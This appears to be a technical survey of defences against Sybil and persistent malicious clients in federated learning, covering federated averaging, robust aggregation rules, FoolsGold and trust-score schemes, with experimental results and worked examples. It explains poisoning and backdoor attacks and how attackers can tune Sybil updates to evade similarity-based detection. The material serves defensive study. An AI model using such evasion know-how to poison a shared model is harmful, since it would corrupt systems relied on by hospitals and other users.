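# Reputation-based defences against Sybil and persistent malicious clients in federated learning

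## Federated learning, Sybil clients and the need for memory

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the devices or institutions that collected them. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results and sends the improved model back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because photographs and typed messages are good training data that people would rather not upload to a data centre. Hospitals and banks have a similar problem with their records, and Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, list healthcare and finance among the sectors now adopting the method.

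This arrangement protects the clients' data but leaves the server exposed. The server receives a long list of numbers from each client. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* that it controls neither the data behind those numbers nor the numbers themselves, so a client can send anything. Where anyone may join, one adversary can also enter as many clients at once, using fake identities called Sybils. Reputation-based defences keep a record of what each client has sent and give less weight, or none, to clients whose record looks malicious.

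### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server holds a model, which for present purposes is a vector of parameters *w*. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them *w*. Each chosen client *k* trains the model on its own *n*ₖ examples, usually for several passes, and arrives at a slightly different vector *w*ₖ. The difference between the two, Δₖ = *w*ₖ − *w*, is the client's update. The server then computes

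*w*(new) = *w* + Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) Δₖ

where *n* is the total number of examples across the clients in that round. This formula is the aggregation rule known as federated averaging.

The weights *n*ₖ / *n* are sensible if every client is honest, since a hospital with 100,000 admissions should count for more than one with 9,000. But the server learns *n*ₖ from the client. Raj and colleagues describe clients that train on a small dataset and claim a large one to collect bigger rewards, and an attacker can do the same to gain influence. If ten honest clients hold 1,000 examples each, an adversary that declares 10,000 gets half the total weight. If the server instead ignores declared sizes and weights all clients equally, the adversary can still get half the weight by registering ten clients. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and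 Alencar, 2026) describes the same problem, that influence depends on head count or declared sample size, both of which an adversary with many identities can fake.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client who knows the other updates can force any fixed weighted average to equal any vector it chooses. The client sends an update that cancels everyone else's and adds the desired result, scaled up to offset its own small weight. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues add that late in training the client can estimate the sum of the other updates without knowing them, because they change little from round to round. However, among a hundred equally weighted clients, the forged update has to be roughly a hundred times as large as the change it is meant to cause, and a server can easily check for that. An attacker with Sybils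 avoids this problem because each fake client can send an update of ordinary size.

### What one or two Sybils can do

Attacks on the model fall into two types. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy or prevents training from converging. Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone, so users have less reason to notice. An attacker can do this by flipping labels, such as training on pictures of one digit labelled as another, or by planting a backdoor, a small pattern that triggers the wrong answer wherever it appears. Sybils can amplify either type of attack. A persistent malicious client, which attacks over many rounds under one identity, may act alone.

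The damage a given number of Sybils does depends on how data are distributed across the honest clients. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled all the examples and dealt them out. They are non-IID when the distributions differ, as they normally do on phones, because each phone's data reflect one person's habits.

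Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, ran a small experiment that shows the effect in an extreme non-IID case. They used the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and gave each of ten honest clients all the examples of a different digit. The clients trained a simple softmax classifier for 3,000 rounds, each computing its update from 50 randomly drawn examples per round. The attackers added one or two Sybils, each holding images of 1s labelled as 7s.

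| Sybils added | 1s classified correctly | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

Only one of the ten honest clients had any 1s to contribute, so an attacker needed just two Sybils to outweigh it. With one Sybil, the true and false updates about 1s carried equal weight, and the model still classified most 1s correctly. With two, the false updates had twice the weight of the true ones, and the model failed to recognise any 1s, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell by less than two points. The attacker had a majority among the clients contributing updates about 1s, although Sybils made up only a sixth of all clients. Real federations rarely leave a whole class to one client, and an attacker would need more accounts if fifty clients held 1s, but could still succeed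 by registering enough of them.

### Robust aggregation and the honest majority

The older line of defence replaces the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot shift much. Its literature calls a client that may send anything "Byzantine". The coordinate-wise median, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, takes the middle value among the clients for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean, from the same paper, discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, works on whole updates. With *n* clients, of which at most *f* are malicious, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the lowest score. All three rely on honest clients outnumbering the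 others. If three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a parameter and two Sybils send 50, the median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean with two values dropped from each end. With two more Sybils sending 50, the median becomes 50. Krum fails in the same circumstances, because the updates in a large enough group of near-identical ones are closest to their neighbours and so get the lowest scores.

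The formal conditions are consistent with this. Krum's original guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so twelve clients can include at most four attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains an adapted version that tolerates any *f* < *n*/2. No rule based only on the updates can do better, because if half the clients follow one coherent objective and half follow another, the updates give no reason to prefer either half. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular variant that keeps several updates rather than one, is robust, but better proofs will not raise this limit.

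Tertulino and colleagues tested robust aggregation rules with Sybils making up a third and then half of the clients. They split hospital records among ten simulated hospitals, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, and let Sybils join from the tenth round. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 for guessing. Some Sybils trained on real records with the outcomes inverted, so their updates came from the same procedure as honest ones. With five of these Sybils, the median scored 0.883, the trimmed mean 0.879 and Krum 0.889, close to their results without an attack, while plain averaging fell to 0.741. With ten, the three robust rules scored 0.186, 0.191 and 0.113, far worse than guessing, because the model had learned the inverted outcomes well. The experimenters had told the rules how many Sybils to expect, within the limits each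 rule allows, but a real server would not know this number.

The guarantee requires an honest majority, but attackers do not automatically win once they reach half. In the same study, Krum withstood ten Sybils that sent random vectors with individual noise added, because their updates lay too far apart to form a cluster. An honest majority is also not always enough. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh returned to the set-up with one digit per client and raised the number of Sybils from zero to nine, always fewer than the ten honest clients. The median and the trimmed mean both failed as the number grew, and MultiKrum did especially badly. It discarded the honest clients as outliers because they held different digits and sent widely scattered updates, while the Sybils shared one dataset and sent similar ones.

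### Why one round is weak evidence

Honest updates are noisy because a client typically computes each step from a small random batch of its data, and a different batch would give a somewhat different result. Even a minority of attackers can hide a small malicious change in that noise and repeat it every round without sending an update that stands out.

Suppose an attacker shifts one parameter of its update by *d* in each round, and the noise has standard deviation *s* and is independent from round to round. If *d* = 0.1*s*, the server has no realistic chance of detecting the shift in a single round. But over *T* rounds, shifts in a constant direction add up to *Td*, whereas independent noise partly cancels and its sum grows only to about *s*√*T*. The ratio of the two is (*d*/*s*)√*T*. For *d* = 0.1*s*, the accumulated shift equals one standard deviation of the accumulated noise after 100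 rounds, two after 400 and three after 900. Even two standard deviations is weak evidence of an attack, since about one honest client in 44 will drift that far in the same direction by chance.

Aggregation rules without memory cannot use this effect. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved a general result for methods whose output stays the same if the clients' names are reshuffled in each round, which include Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. For every such method, there are training problems on which an error remains however long training continues. This error is at least proportional to the fraction of malicious clients times the variance of the noise. They note that a client's index carries information only when the server tracks updates over several rounds.

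Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) had shown the effect in practice in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Four of their ten workers colluded to shift the average by 0.3 standard deviations in every round while an image classifier trained. When the server combined updates using the median or Krum, the classifier ended at about 21% accuracy on a task with ten classes. (Four attackers in ten is more than Krum tolerates, but with three it still reached only 22.4%.) When the server instead compared each worker's accumulated updates with the others', accuracy reached about 92%, the same as with no attack. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where at *d* = 0.3*s* the shift passes two standard deviations after about 45 rounds.

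These conditions favour memory because the ten workers took part in every round, whereas McMahan and colleagues expected a phone to join only a few rounds a day. If the server picks one client in ten each round, a client needs around 4,000 rounds to appear 400 times. A harder problem is that the calculation treats honest deviations as pure noise. That is fair for IID data, but an honest client with unusual data also deviates in a constant direction, and its deviations add up in proportion to *T* just as an attacker's do. A long record will therefore show that a client differs from the rest, but not whether the difference is malicious.

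Accumulation also makes it easier to compare clients with each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length, which is useful because an attacker can easily rescale an update but has to keep to a certain direction to achieve its goal. Suppose two Sybils share a push of length *d* in every round, and each adds its own independent random noise of length *s*. In a model with many parameters, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so after *T* rounds the cosine similarity of the two summed histories is about *Td*² / (*Td*² + *s*²). With *d* = 0.1*s*, that is 0.01 after one round, 0.5 after 100 and 0.8 after 400. The summed histories of two honest clients would also grow more similar if their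 data happened to pull the same way.

Reputation-based defences use such a record in different ways. Between them they rely on three assumptions, though few need all three. The first is that Sybils send more similar updates than honest clients do, because one adversary controls them. FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, depends directly on this assumption, but an adversary who writes every Sybil's updates can try to make them differ. The second is that a client's past conduct helps predict its next update. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) deals with attackers that come and go, for whom an old record may be misleading. The third is that the server can recognise the same client in round 1 and round 400. Federated averaging does not require this. McMahan and colleagues noted that its formula doesn't use an update's source, and suggested that clients could send updates through an anonymity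 network such as Tor. Sybils can exploit the lack of a recognisable identity by leaving and rejoining under new names. If malicious clients can change identity every round, the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved applies to every method, with or without memory.

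## Penalising clients whose updates resemble one another: FoolsGold

FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats very close agreement between clients as a sign of fraud. The server compares every client's updates with every other client's and reduces the weight of any client whose updates nearly match another's. Krum and the median instead favour updates that agree, so a large enough group of Sybils can control their output. FoolsGold requires no estimate of the number of attackers and no change to the clients' software.

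### Why more Sybils could be easier to find

An attacker who registers fifty clients to make a model read 1s as 7s needs all fifty to push the parameters in the same direction, because updates in different directions cancel when the server adds them. Honest clients each train on their own data, which Fung and colleagues expect to differ enough for the updates to differ too. Sybils can vary the direction of their updates to look different, but this weakens the attack. Random batches hide the Sybils' shared direction only in the short run.

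Some geometry supports the claim that numbers make hiding harder. Suppose each of *n* Sybils sends an update of length 1 whose cosine similarity with the attacker's intended direction is *c*. The rest of the update is padding, chosen to make the Sybils look different from one another. The sum of the updates has length at least *nc*. Its squared length is also *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*m*, where *m* is the average cosine similarity between pairs of Sybils. Together these give

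*m* ≥ (*nc*² − 1) / (*n* − 1)

With *c* = 0.8, two Sybils can reduce their similarity to 0.28, but ten cannot get their average pairwise similarity below 0.60, and a hundred cannot get it below about 0.64. Because all the updates must point partly in the same direction, the lowest average similarity they can achieve rises with each added Sybil, though it levels off at *c*². An attacker who accepts *c* = 0.6 can therefore add any number of Sybils and keep every pair's similarity below 0.36, provided the model has enough parameters.

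FoolsGold also does not require an honest majority. It assumes only that at least one honest client holds examples of each class, since otherwise the model could not learn that class under any defence based on updates. The server must see each client's update separately, which rules out secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Fung and colleagues leave oversized updates to existing checks on magnitude, and they claim only to defend against targeted poisoning by Sybils that share a poisoned dataset and stay in the federation.

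### Measuring resemblance

In round *T* the server adds up everything that client *i* has sent so far:

*H*ᵢ = Δᵢ,₁ + Δᵢ,₂ + … + Δᵢ,*T*

This sum is the client's update history. It contains the unweighted updates, so a client whose weight has fallen to zero still accumulates history. Early and recent rounds count equally.

The server then decides which parameters to compare. Some have no effect on the model's answers, such as those attached to the edge pixels in MNIST, which are always black. Two Sybils could give these parameters different arbitrary values and look unrelated while making the same attack. To prevent this, the server measures the importance of each output-layer parameter by its size in the current global model. It can drop the parameters below a threshold or weight each by its importance, and it normalises the result across classes so that no class dominates.

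In a deep network, the server compares clients' updates only in the output layer, where a parameter's size relates directly to the predicted probabilities. VGGNet11, one of the networks in the 2020 evaluation, has 128 million parameters, nearly all of them in other layers. Fung and colleagues left the question of how to use those layers to future work.

For every pair of clients the server now computes the cosine similarity *cs*ᵢⱼ between *H*ᵢ and *H*ⱼ over the important parameters. It records each client's highest similarity with any other client:

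*v*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of *cs*ᵢⱼ

Average similarity would be much easier to evade than maximum similarity. Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 with each other and 0 with each of 98 honest clients. Each Sybil's average similarity to the other clients is about 0.01, while its maximum is 0.98. Adding a new client can raise an existing client's maximum but cannot lower it.

### Turning resemblance into a weight

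An honest client can resemble the Sybils by accident. A client that holds genuine 7s pushes the model towards answering 7, and so do Sybils that hold 1s labelled as 7s. Fung and colleagues deal with this through a step they call pardoning. It relies on the Sybils resembling one another more than they resemble the honest client. Whenever *v*ⱼ > *v*ᵢ, the server replaces *cs*ᵢⱼ with

*cs*ᵢⱼ × *v*ᵢ / *v*ⱼ

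in client *i*'s row only. The honest client's similarity to a Sybil shrinks, while the Sybil's similarity to the honest client stays as it was. Two Sybils with equal maxima get no reduction from each other.

The server then uses the pardoned similarities to give each client a provisional weight, αᵢ = 1 − max *cs*ᵢⱼ, and divides all the weights by the largest, so the most distinctive client gets a weight of 1. This rescaling protects honest clients when there are no attackers. If every pair of honest clients had a similarity of 0.5, each client's weight would rise from 0.5 to 1.

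Weights of this kind would still leave an opening, because even very similar Sybils rarely reach a cosine similarity of exactly 1. If each of 990 Sybils kept a weight of 0.02, together they would have a weight of nearly 20, about twice that of ten honest clients. The server therefore applies a logit function, which pushes low weights down and high weights up:

αᵢ ← κ ( ln[αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)] + 0.5 )

It then clips the result to the range [0, 1]. The operator chooses the confidence parameter κ.

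With κ = 1, the formula gives 0 when ln[α / (1 − α)] = −0.5, so α / (1 − α) = *e*^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and α ≈ 0.378. It gives 1 when the logarithm is 0.5, at α ≈ 0.622. A client whose rescaled weight is below 0.378 therefore loses all influence, and one above 0.622 has its update applied in full. Between these cut-offs, the final weight rises steadily, passing 0.5 at α = 0.5.

If at least one honest client resembles no other client, rescaling changes almost nothing, so clients with a similarity above 0.622 lose all their weight and those below 0.378 keep all of it. The two Sybils that reduced their similarity to 0.28 would then both keep full weight, for a total of 2. Ten Sybils making the same compromise (*c* = 0.8), with a similarity of 0.60 between every pair, would each have a weight of about 0.09, for a total just under 1. A hundred would have no weight, so an attacker with *c* = 0.8 loses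 influence by adding Sybils. With *c* = 0.6 the attacker gains influence, because every Sybil's similarity stays below 0.378 and each new Sybil adds 1 to the total. Tertulino and colleagues found that FoolsGold fails once each Sybil adds enough independent noise.

Finally, the server adds the weighted updates to the model:

*w*(new) = *w* + Σᵢ αᵢ Δᵢ

The number of examples each client declares no longer appears in the formula, so an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating it.

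Fung and colleagues used κ = 1 in their experiments, the only value at which the formula above agrees with their appendix on convergence. In the formula, changing κ leaves the lower cut-off at 0.378 and moves only the upper one, which falls to 0.5 at κ = 2. In the appendix, the cut-offs spread apart as κ grows, to 0.269 and 0.731 at κ = 2. The formula would give the appendix's values if it divided the logarithm by κ instead of multiplying the whole expression by κ.

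The same appendix proves that if the Sybils' weights go to 0 and the honest clients' weights go to 1, training converges as it would with the honest clients alone. At κ = 1, ignoring rescaling, these weights require the Sybils' similarities to end up above 0.622 and the similarity between any two honest clients to be no higher than 0.378. Whether the similarities meet these thresholds depends on the data, and the proof assumes that they do.

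### A worked example with four clients

Suppose two honest clients, A and B, share a federation with two Sybils, S1 and S2. The Sybils' histories have a similarity of 0.98. Client A happens to have a similarity of 0.30 to each Sybil. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.10.

A's highest similarity is 0.30 and each Sybil's is 0.98, so pardoning multiplies A's similarity to the Sybils by 0.30 / 0.98, reducing it to 0.092. The largest value in A's row is now its similarity to B, which stays at 0.10 because B's maximum is lower than A's. In B's row, the similarity to A falls from 0.10 to 0.033 and the similarity to the Sybils falls to 0.010. The Sybils' similarity to each other stays at 0.98 because their maxima are equal.

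| Step (κ = 1) | A | B | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity *v* | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highest similarity after pardoning | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 1 minus that similarity | 0.900 | 0.967 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| After dividing by the largest | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| After the logit | 3.10 | infinite | −3.36 | −3.36 |
| Final weight after clipping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

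The server adds the updates of A and B in full and ignores both Sybils. (The infinite value for B comes from dividing by zero in the logit, and working code has to guard against it.)

In this example A would have received full weight even without pardoning, because its rescaled weight would have been 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78, well above the cut-off. Pardoning matters when the accidental resemblance is stronger. If A's similarity to the Sybils were 0.60, its rescaled weight without pardoning would be 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44, which the logit would turn into a final weight of 0.28. With pardoning, the similarity falls to 0.37 and the rescaled weight rises to 0.64, so A again receives full weight, while the Sybils get 0 in both cases.

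### Tests with up to 990 Sybils

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four classification tasks. In the basic set-up they gave each class to a single honest client, so the number of honest clients equalled the number of classes.

| Dataset | Task | Training setup | Honest clients | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | Softmax classifier, batches of 50 | 10 | 3,000 |
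| VGGFace2 | Recognising faces | SqueezeNet and VGGNet11, batches of 8 | 10 | 500 |
| KDDCup | Classifying network traffic, including intrusions | Softmax classifier, batches of 50 | 23 | 3,000 |
| Amazon | Classifying the text of product reviews | Softmax classifier, batches of 10 | 50 | 100 |

The tasks differ in ways that affect how similar clients look. KDDCup has 41 input features, and its classes range from as few as five examples to more than 280,000. Amazon has 10,000 features but only 1,500 examples.

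They ran standard attacks against these models. On every dataset, one attacker or five Sybils tried to make the model mistake one class for another. On every dataset except KDDCup, five groups of five Sybils also attacked at once, each targeting its own pair of classes. On KDDCup, the simultaneous attacks instead labelled five kinds of malicious traffic as normal. The largest attack set 990 Sybils against the ten honest MNIST clients, making up 99% of the federation.

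Fung and colleagues reported these results for the two image tasks. The attack rate is the share of targeted test examples that the model assigns to the class the attacker chose.

| Attack on a server using FoolsGold | Test accuracy | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 92% | – |
| MNIST, 5 Sybils | 91% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 990 Sybils | 91% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 1 attacker | 74% | 23% |
| VGGFace2, no attack | 78% | – |
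| VGGFace2, 5 Sybils | 78% | 0.1% |
| VGGFace2, 1 attacker | 62% | 44% |

Without an attack, FoolsGold was no less accurate than ordinary federated averaging, which reached 91% on MNIST and 75% on VGGFace2. Increasing the number of Sybils from five to 990 made no measurable difference. A lone attacker did far more damage than 990 Sybils, because it had no accomplice whose updates resembled its own.

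The choice of target made little difference either. Fung and colleagues repeated the five-Sybil attack on MNIST, trying to make the model classify each digit as each of the others. The highest attack rate was 2%.

Fung and colleagues also included FoolsGold in the comparison in which MultiKrum, the median and the trimmed mean failed as the number of Sybils grew to nine. They gave MultiKrum the exact number of Sybils and ran the trimmed mean with either 10% or 20% of the values dropped. They tested label flipping and a backdoor meant to make the model classify any image with a white pixel in the bottom-right corner as a 7. FoolsGold resisted both attacks even with nine Sybils. It worked about equally well whether clients sent the result of one training step or several.

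The comparison favours FoolsGold, because giving every honest client a different digit makes honest updates about as dissimilar as they can be. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, confirmed that two of the older rules, the median and the trimmed mean, cannot effectively stop attacks that continue over many rounds, but it found that another, Krum, was reliable against them. Krum failed against a single-round attack in which the attackers' scaled-up updates lay closer to one another than to the honest ones. None of the robust aggregation rules in the benchmark, including FoolsGold, reliably stopped attacks that the adversary had optimised against the model.

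Fung and colleagues also tested Reject on Negative Influence (RONI), in which the server applies an update to the model, measures the change in accuracy on its own test data, and rejects the update if accuracy falls. They gave the server 10,000 examples covering all digits and ran the five-Sybil attack. In every round the Sybils received negative scores, but so did nine of the ten honest clients, because a client with only 4s, for example, sends an update that makes the model worse at recognising other digits. The exception was the client with the 1s, the class the Sybils were attacking. RONI therefore could not separate the Sybils from most of the honest clients, although only the Sybils duplicated one another in this experiment.

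More recent evidence comes from hospital data, where honest clients have much more in common. In the study by Tertulino and colleagues, FoolsGold was the only defence based on the content of updates that withstood identical Sybils at every proportion tested, although identical Sybils are the easiest case for a method that penalises similar updates. It also scored an AUC of about 0.89 against Sybils that trained on inverted outcomes, the attack that brought Krum, the median and the trimmed mean below 0.2 when half the clients were Sybils. FoolsGold's success therefore does not depend on each honest client having a class of its own.

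FoolsGold takes little computation in small federations. Fung and colleagues timed it with 10 to 50 clients and found that it took less than 1.5 seconds even with 50, most of it spent comparing clients in pairs. The slowdown was noticeable for a small MNIST model trained on a CPU but negligible for a deep network trained on a GPU, because the deep network took much longer to train. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 pairs for 50 clients to 499,500 for the 1,000 clients in the largest attack. Fung and colleagues had not optimised their code, and they pointed to faster ways of comparing update directions at scale.

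### Removing one component at a time

Fung and colleagues tested what each part of the design contributes by switching off the history, the pardoning and the logit in turn, each time using an attack that the missing part should handle. In the table below, the target class is the one the attacker wants the model to predict, such as 7 when the Sybils label 1s as 7s.

| Test | Version | Attack rate | Overall error | Error on the target class |
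|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 Sybils with noisy updates | With history | 0.26% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
| | Without history | 35.3% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| KDDCup, five attacks at once | With pardoning | 0.57% | 4.1% | 19.7% |
| | Without pardoning | 0% | 19.8% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, 990 Sybils | With logit | 0.18% | 15.6% | 17.1% |
| | Without logit | 92.9% | 47.3% | 19.1% |

Removing the logit had the largest effect, raising the attack rate from 0.18% to 92.9%, because the 990 Sybils kept small weights that together overwhelmed the honest clients. At a weight of 0.02 each, fifty Sybils would have had as much weight as the one client that held genuine examples of the attacked digit.

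In the KDDCup test, pardoning protected an honest client, and the attack failed with or without it. The Sybils labelled malicious traffic as normal, so their updates resembled those of the client that held the real examples of normal traffic. Without pardoning, the server penalised that client too, and the model misclassified 99.9% of normal traffic. Normal traffic makes up about a fifth of the dataset, so these mistakes account for almost all of the 19.8% overall error. The attack rate alone would not have revealed this problem, because it was slightly lower without pardoning.

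The history test made the Sybils' updates noisy by poisoning only 80% of their data and computing each update from a single random example. In a typical round, about one Sybil in five therefore sent an update based on a correctly labelled image. When the server compared only the current round's updates, it often failed to link the Sybils, and the model classified 35.3% of the targeted digits as the attacker wanted. Comparing the sums of all past updates reduced this to 0.26%.

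### What the experiments say about memory

That last comparison is the main experimental evidence that FoolsGold benefits from a long record, because most of the other experiments did not use one. Fung and colleagues state in both the 2018 and the 2020 paper that their experiments used κ = 1, with neither the update history nor the importance filter, except where they tested those parts separately. The server that resisted 990 Sybils therefore compared only updates from a single round. In that configuration FoolsGold, like Krum, keeps no memory between rounds, although it penalises similar updates, which Krum favours.

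The headline results are still good evidence that Sybils sharing a dataset send similar updates, and that a server can use this without knowing how many Sybils there are. They are not evidence that remembering clients' earlier updates helps, and they don't show how the complete algorithm, with history, importance filter, pardoning and logit all switched on, would have performed across the four datasets.

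One round was probably enough because the standard attack on MNIST is so uniform. Each Sybil averages over 50 images of the same digit with the same wrong label, so its updates contain little noise. For two Sybils with a shared push of length *d* and independent noise of length *s*, the earlier formula gives a similarity of 0.9 in the first round if *d* = 3*s*, far above the 0.622 at which a client loses all its weight. History becomes important when the push is small. If *d* = 0.1*s* and honest clients resemble nobody, a server without history would never detect the Sybils, while a server with history would leave them at full weight for the first 60 rounds and remove the last of it only in round 165.

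Two further experiments in the 2018 paper tested how much noise would make the single-round comparison fail. In one, Fung and colleagues mixed poisoned data with correctly labelled data, in proportions from 20% to 80%, and the attack rate on MNIST never exceeded 0.3%. In the other, they varied the batch size from 1 to 100. The attack rate stayed at or near zero except on Amazon with a batch size of 1, where it reached 4.76%. They attribute this to Amazon's 10,000 features, which make the similarity between updates vary more.

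Fung et al. credit the history of each client's updates for the result with mixed data, because a Sybil may look honest in one round but not over many. According to their stated settings, though, that experiment ran without the history. The batch size is a more likely explanation. With 80% poisoned data, a batch of 50 contains about 40 poisoned images, and usually between 34 and 46, so the Sybils' updates look alike in every round. A batch of one contains either a poisoned image or a correct one, so the Sybils' updates can differ. On MNIST, the single-round version withstood mixed data and tiny batches separately but failed when the attacker combined them.

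To use the history, the server must recognise the same client from one round to the next. An attacker who can estimate the Sybils' accumulated similarity can also withhold poisoned updates whenever that similarity gets too high. The single-round version needs no lasting identities, because Sybils that return under new names every round still resemble one another within the round, and the server can penalise them for that.

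## Trust scores that rise and fall with a client's record

FoolsGold detects attackers by the similarity of their updates, so it is weak against a lone attacker. Trust scores do not rely on this similarity. The server judges each client's update when it arrives, keeps a running score for that client, and uses the score to decide how much the client's later updates count.

### Why influence should be earned

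*A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that the server cannot observe a client's training or the effort behind it, only the uploaded updates and the client's pattern of participation.

A test of a single update is often wrong, but a server can judge a client reliably by combining the results from many rounds. Suppose a test flags 60% of a malicious client's updates and 10% of an honest client's. A server that acts on each flag separately accepts 40% of malicious updates. After 20 rounds, the malicious client has 12 flags on average and the honest client has two. If the server excludes every client with seven or more flags, it misses fewer than 1% of malicious clients and wrongly excludes about 0.2% of honest ones.

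Tracking each client's record can also make Sybil attacks harder. An adversary can easily register fifty accounts, and under equal weighting all fifty influence the model immediately. If a new account starts with almost no weight and gains it only by sending useful updates, the adversary has to do useful work through all fifty accounts before the attack can begin. Some adversaries will do that work and attack afterwards, but their updates improve the model in the meantime.

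Clients that merely want to save effort respond to the same pressure. Training uses their computing power and battery, while the better shared model comes later and benefits everyone. The 2025 framework therefore ties rewards to reputation and includes a proof that honest participation is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no client gains by deviating alone. The proof covers clients that want the reward, so it gives little assurance about saboteurs.

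The arithmetic on flags assumes that the test's errors are independent, but the same test may flag an honest client with unusual data in nearly every round. The argument about cost holds only if newcomers start with a low score, yet most of the designs below start them in the middle or at the top of the scale. A client that can return under a new name can also escape any score below the starting value.

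### The parts of a trust score

A designer has to settle how the server judges an update, how the verdict changes the score, what score a newcomer gets, and what the server does with the result. The commonest rule for changing the score is a moving average:

*r*(new) = γ *r*(old) + (1 − γ) *e*

Here *e* is the latest verdict, usually a number between 0 and 1, and γ sets how quickly older verdicts lose weight. The last 13 or 14 verdicts carry half the weight when γ = 0.95, and the last six or seven do when γ = 0.9. A client that the server picks in one round out of ten needs about 135 rounds to collect 13 or 14 verdicts.

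*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) computes trust scores as a moving average with γ = 0.9 and starts every client at 1.0. In one test, 20% of the clients began to reverse their updates in round 10, and their scores fell below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. Around rounds 40 to 50, some attackers temporarily regained trust by sending honest updates. The paper credits the moving average with preventing a fast recovery, but a moving average can rise as quickly as it falls. Ten perfect ratings in a row would lift a score from 0.3 to 0.76.

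A server can also judge a whole round and adjust every participant's reputation together. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server checks after each round whether the model's error has grown too much. If it has, the server multiplies each participant's reputation by a factor below 1. Otherwise, it multiplies by a factor slightly above 1, with reputation capped at 1. It picks clients with higher reputations more often. Honest clients therefore lose reputation when an attacker spoils a round they took part in. Suppose one attacker is enough to spoil a round and the server picks ten of 100 clients at random. With five attackers, 39% of an honest client's rounds would be spoiled, compared with all of an attacker's. With twenty attackers, the honest client's figure would rise to 88%, and the scores of honest clients and attackers would separate much more slowly.

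Servers use the score to weight updates, to select clients or to exclude them. *Secure-CHG* (2026) computes each client's weight from the current round, then raises it if the client's long-term trust is above a reference level and lowers it otherwise. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) uses reputation both to select participants and to weight them. Reputation makes up 30% of the selection score, and the rest comes from suitable hardware (40%), spare capacity (20%) and a fast connection (10%). A client with no reputation but an ideal machine therefore scores 0.7, ahead of a client with a perfect reputation and 0.5 on everything else, which scores 0.65. The system then weights each participant by its reputation times its number of examples, so a client that can overstate its dataset can regain influence it lost through a low reputation.

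### Counting good and bad updates

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) described an early design that treated trust as a probability. The server averages the clients' models and measures each model's cosine similarity to that average. If the mean similarity is below the median, some clients are probably lowering it, and the server discards any model whose similarity is more than two standard deviations below the median. If the mean is above the median, the average may lie close to a group of attackers, so the server discards any model whose similarity is more than two standard deviations above the median. It repeats the check on the remaining models, widening the margin by half a standard deviation each time, until it discards nothing more.

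Each check gives every client a good or bad verdict for the round. The server describes the chance that a client's updates are good by a Beta distribution, a distribution over values between 0 and 1 that it can revise simply by counting. After *g* good and *b* bad verdicts, the expected value is

*p* = (3 + *g*) / (6 + *g* + *b*)

A newcomer starts at 0.5. Ten good verdicts raise the score to 0.81, and ten bad ones lower it to 0.19. The server weights each model that passes the check by *p* times the client's number of examples. It blocks a client for the rest of training once the distribution puts more than 95% probability on a value of 0.5 or less. By the formula, a newcomer reaches that point after six bad verdicts in a row, though Muñoz-González and colleagues give the minimum as five rounds. Old verdicts count as much as new ones, so a client with 20 good verdicts would need 33 bad ones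 to be blocked.

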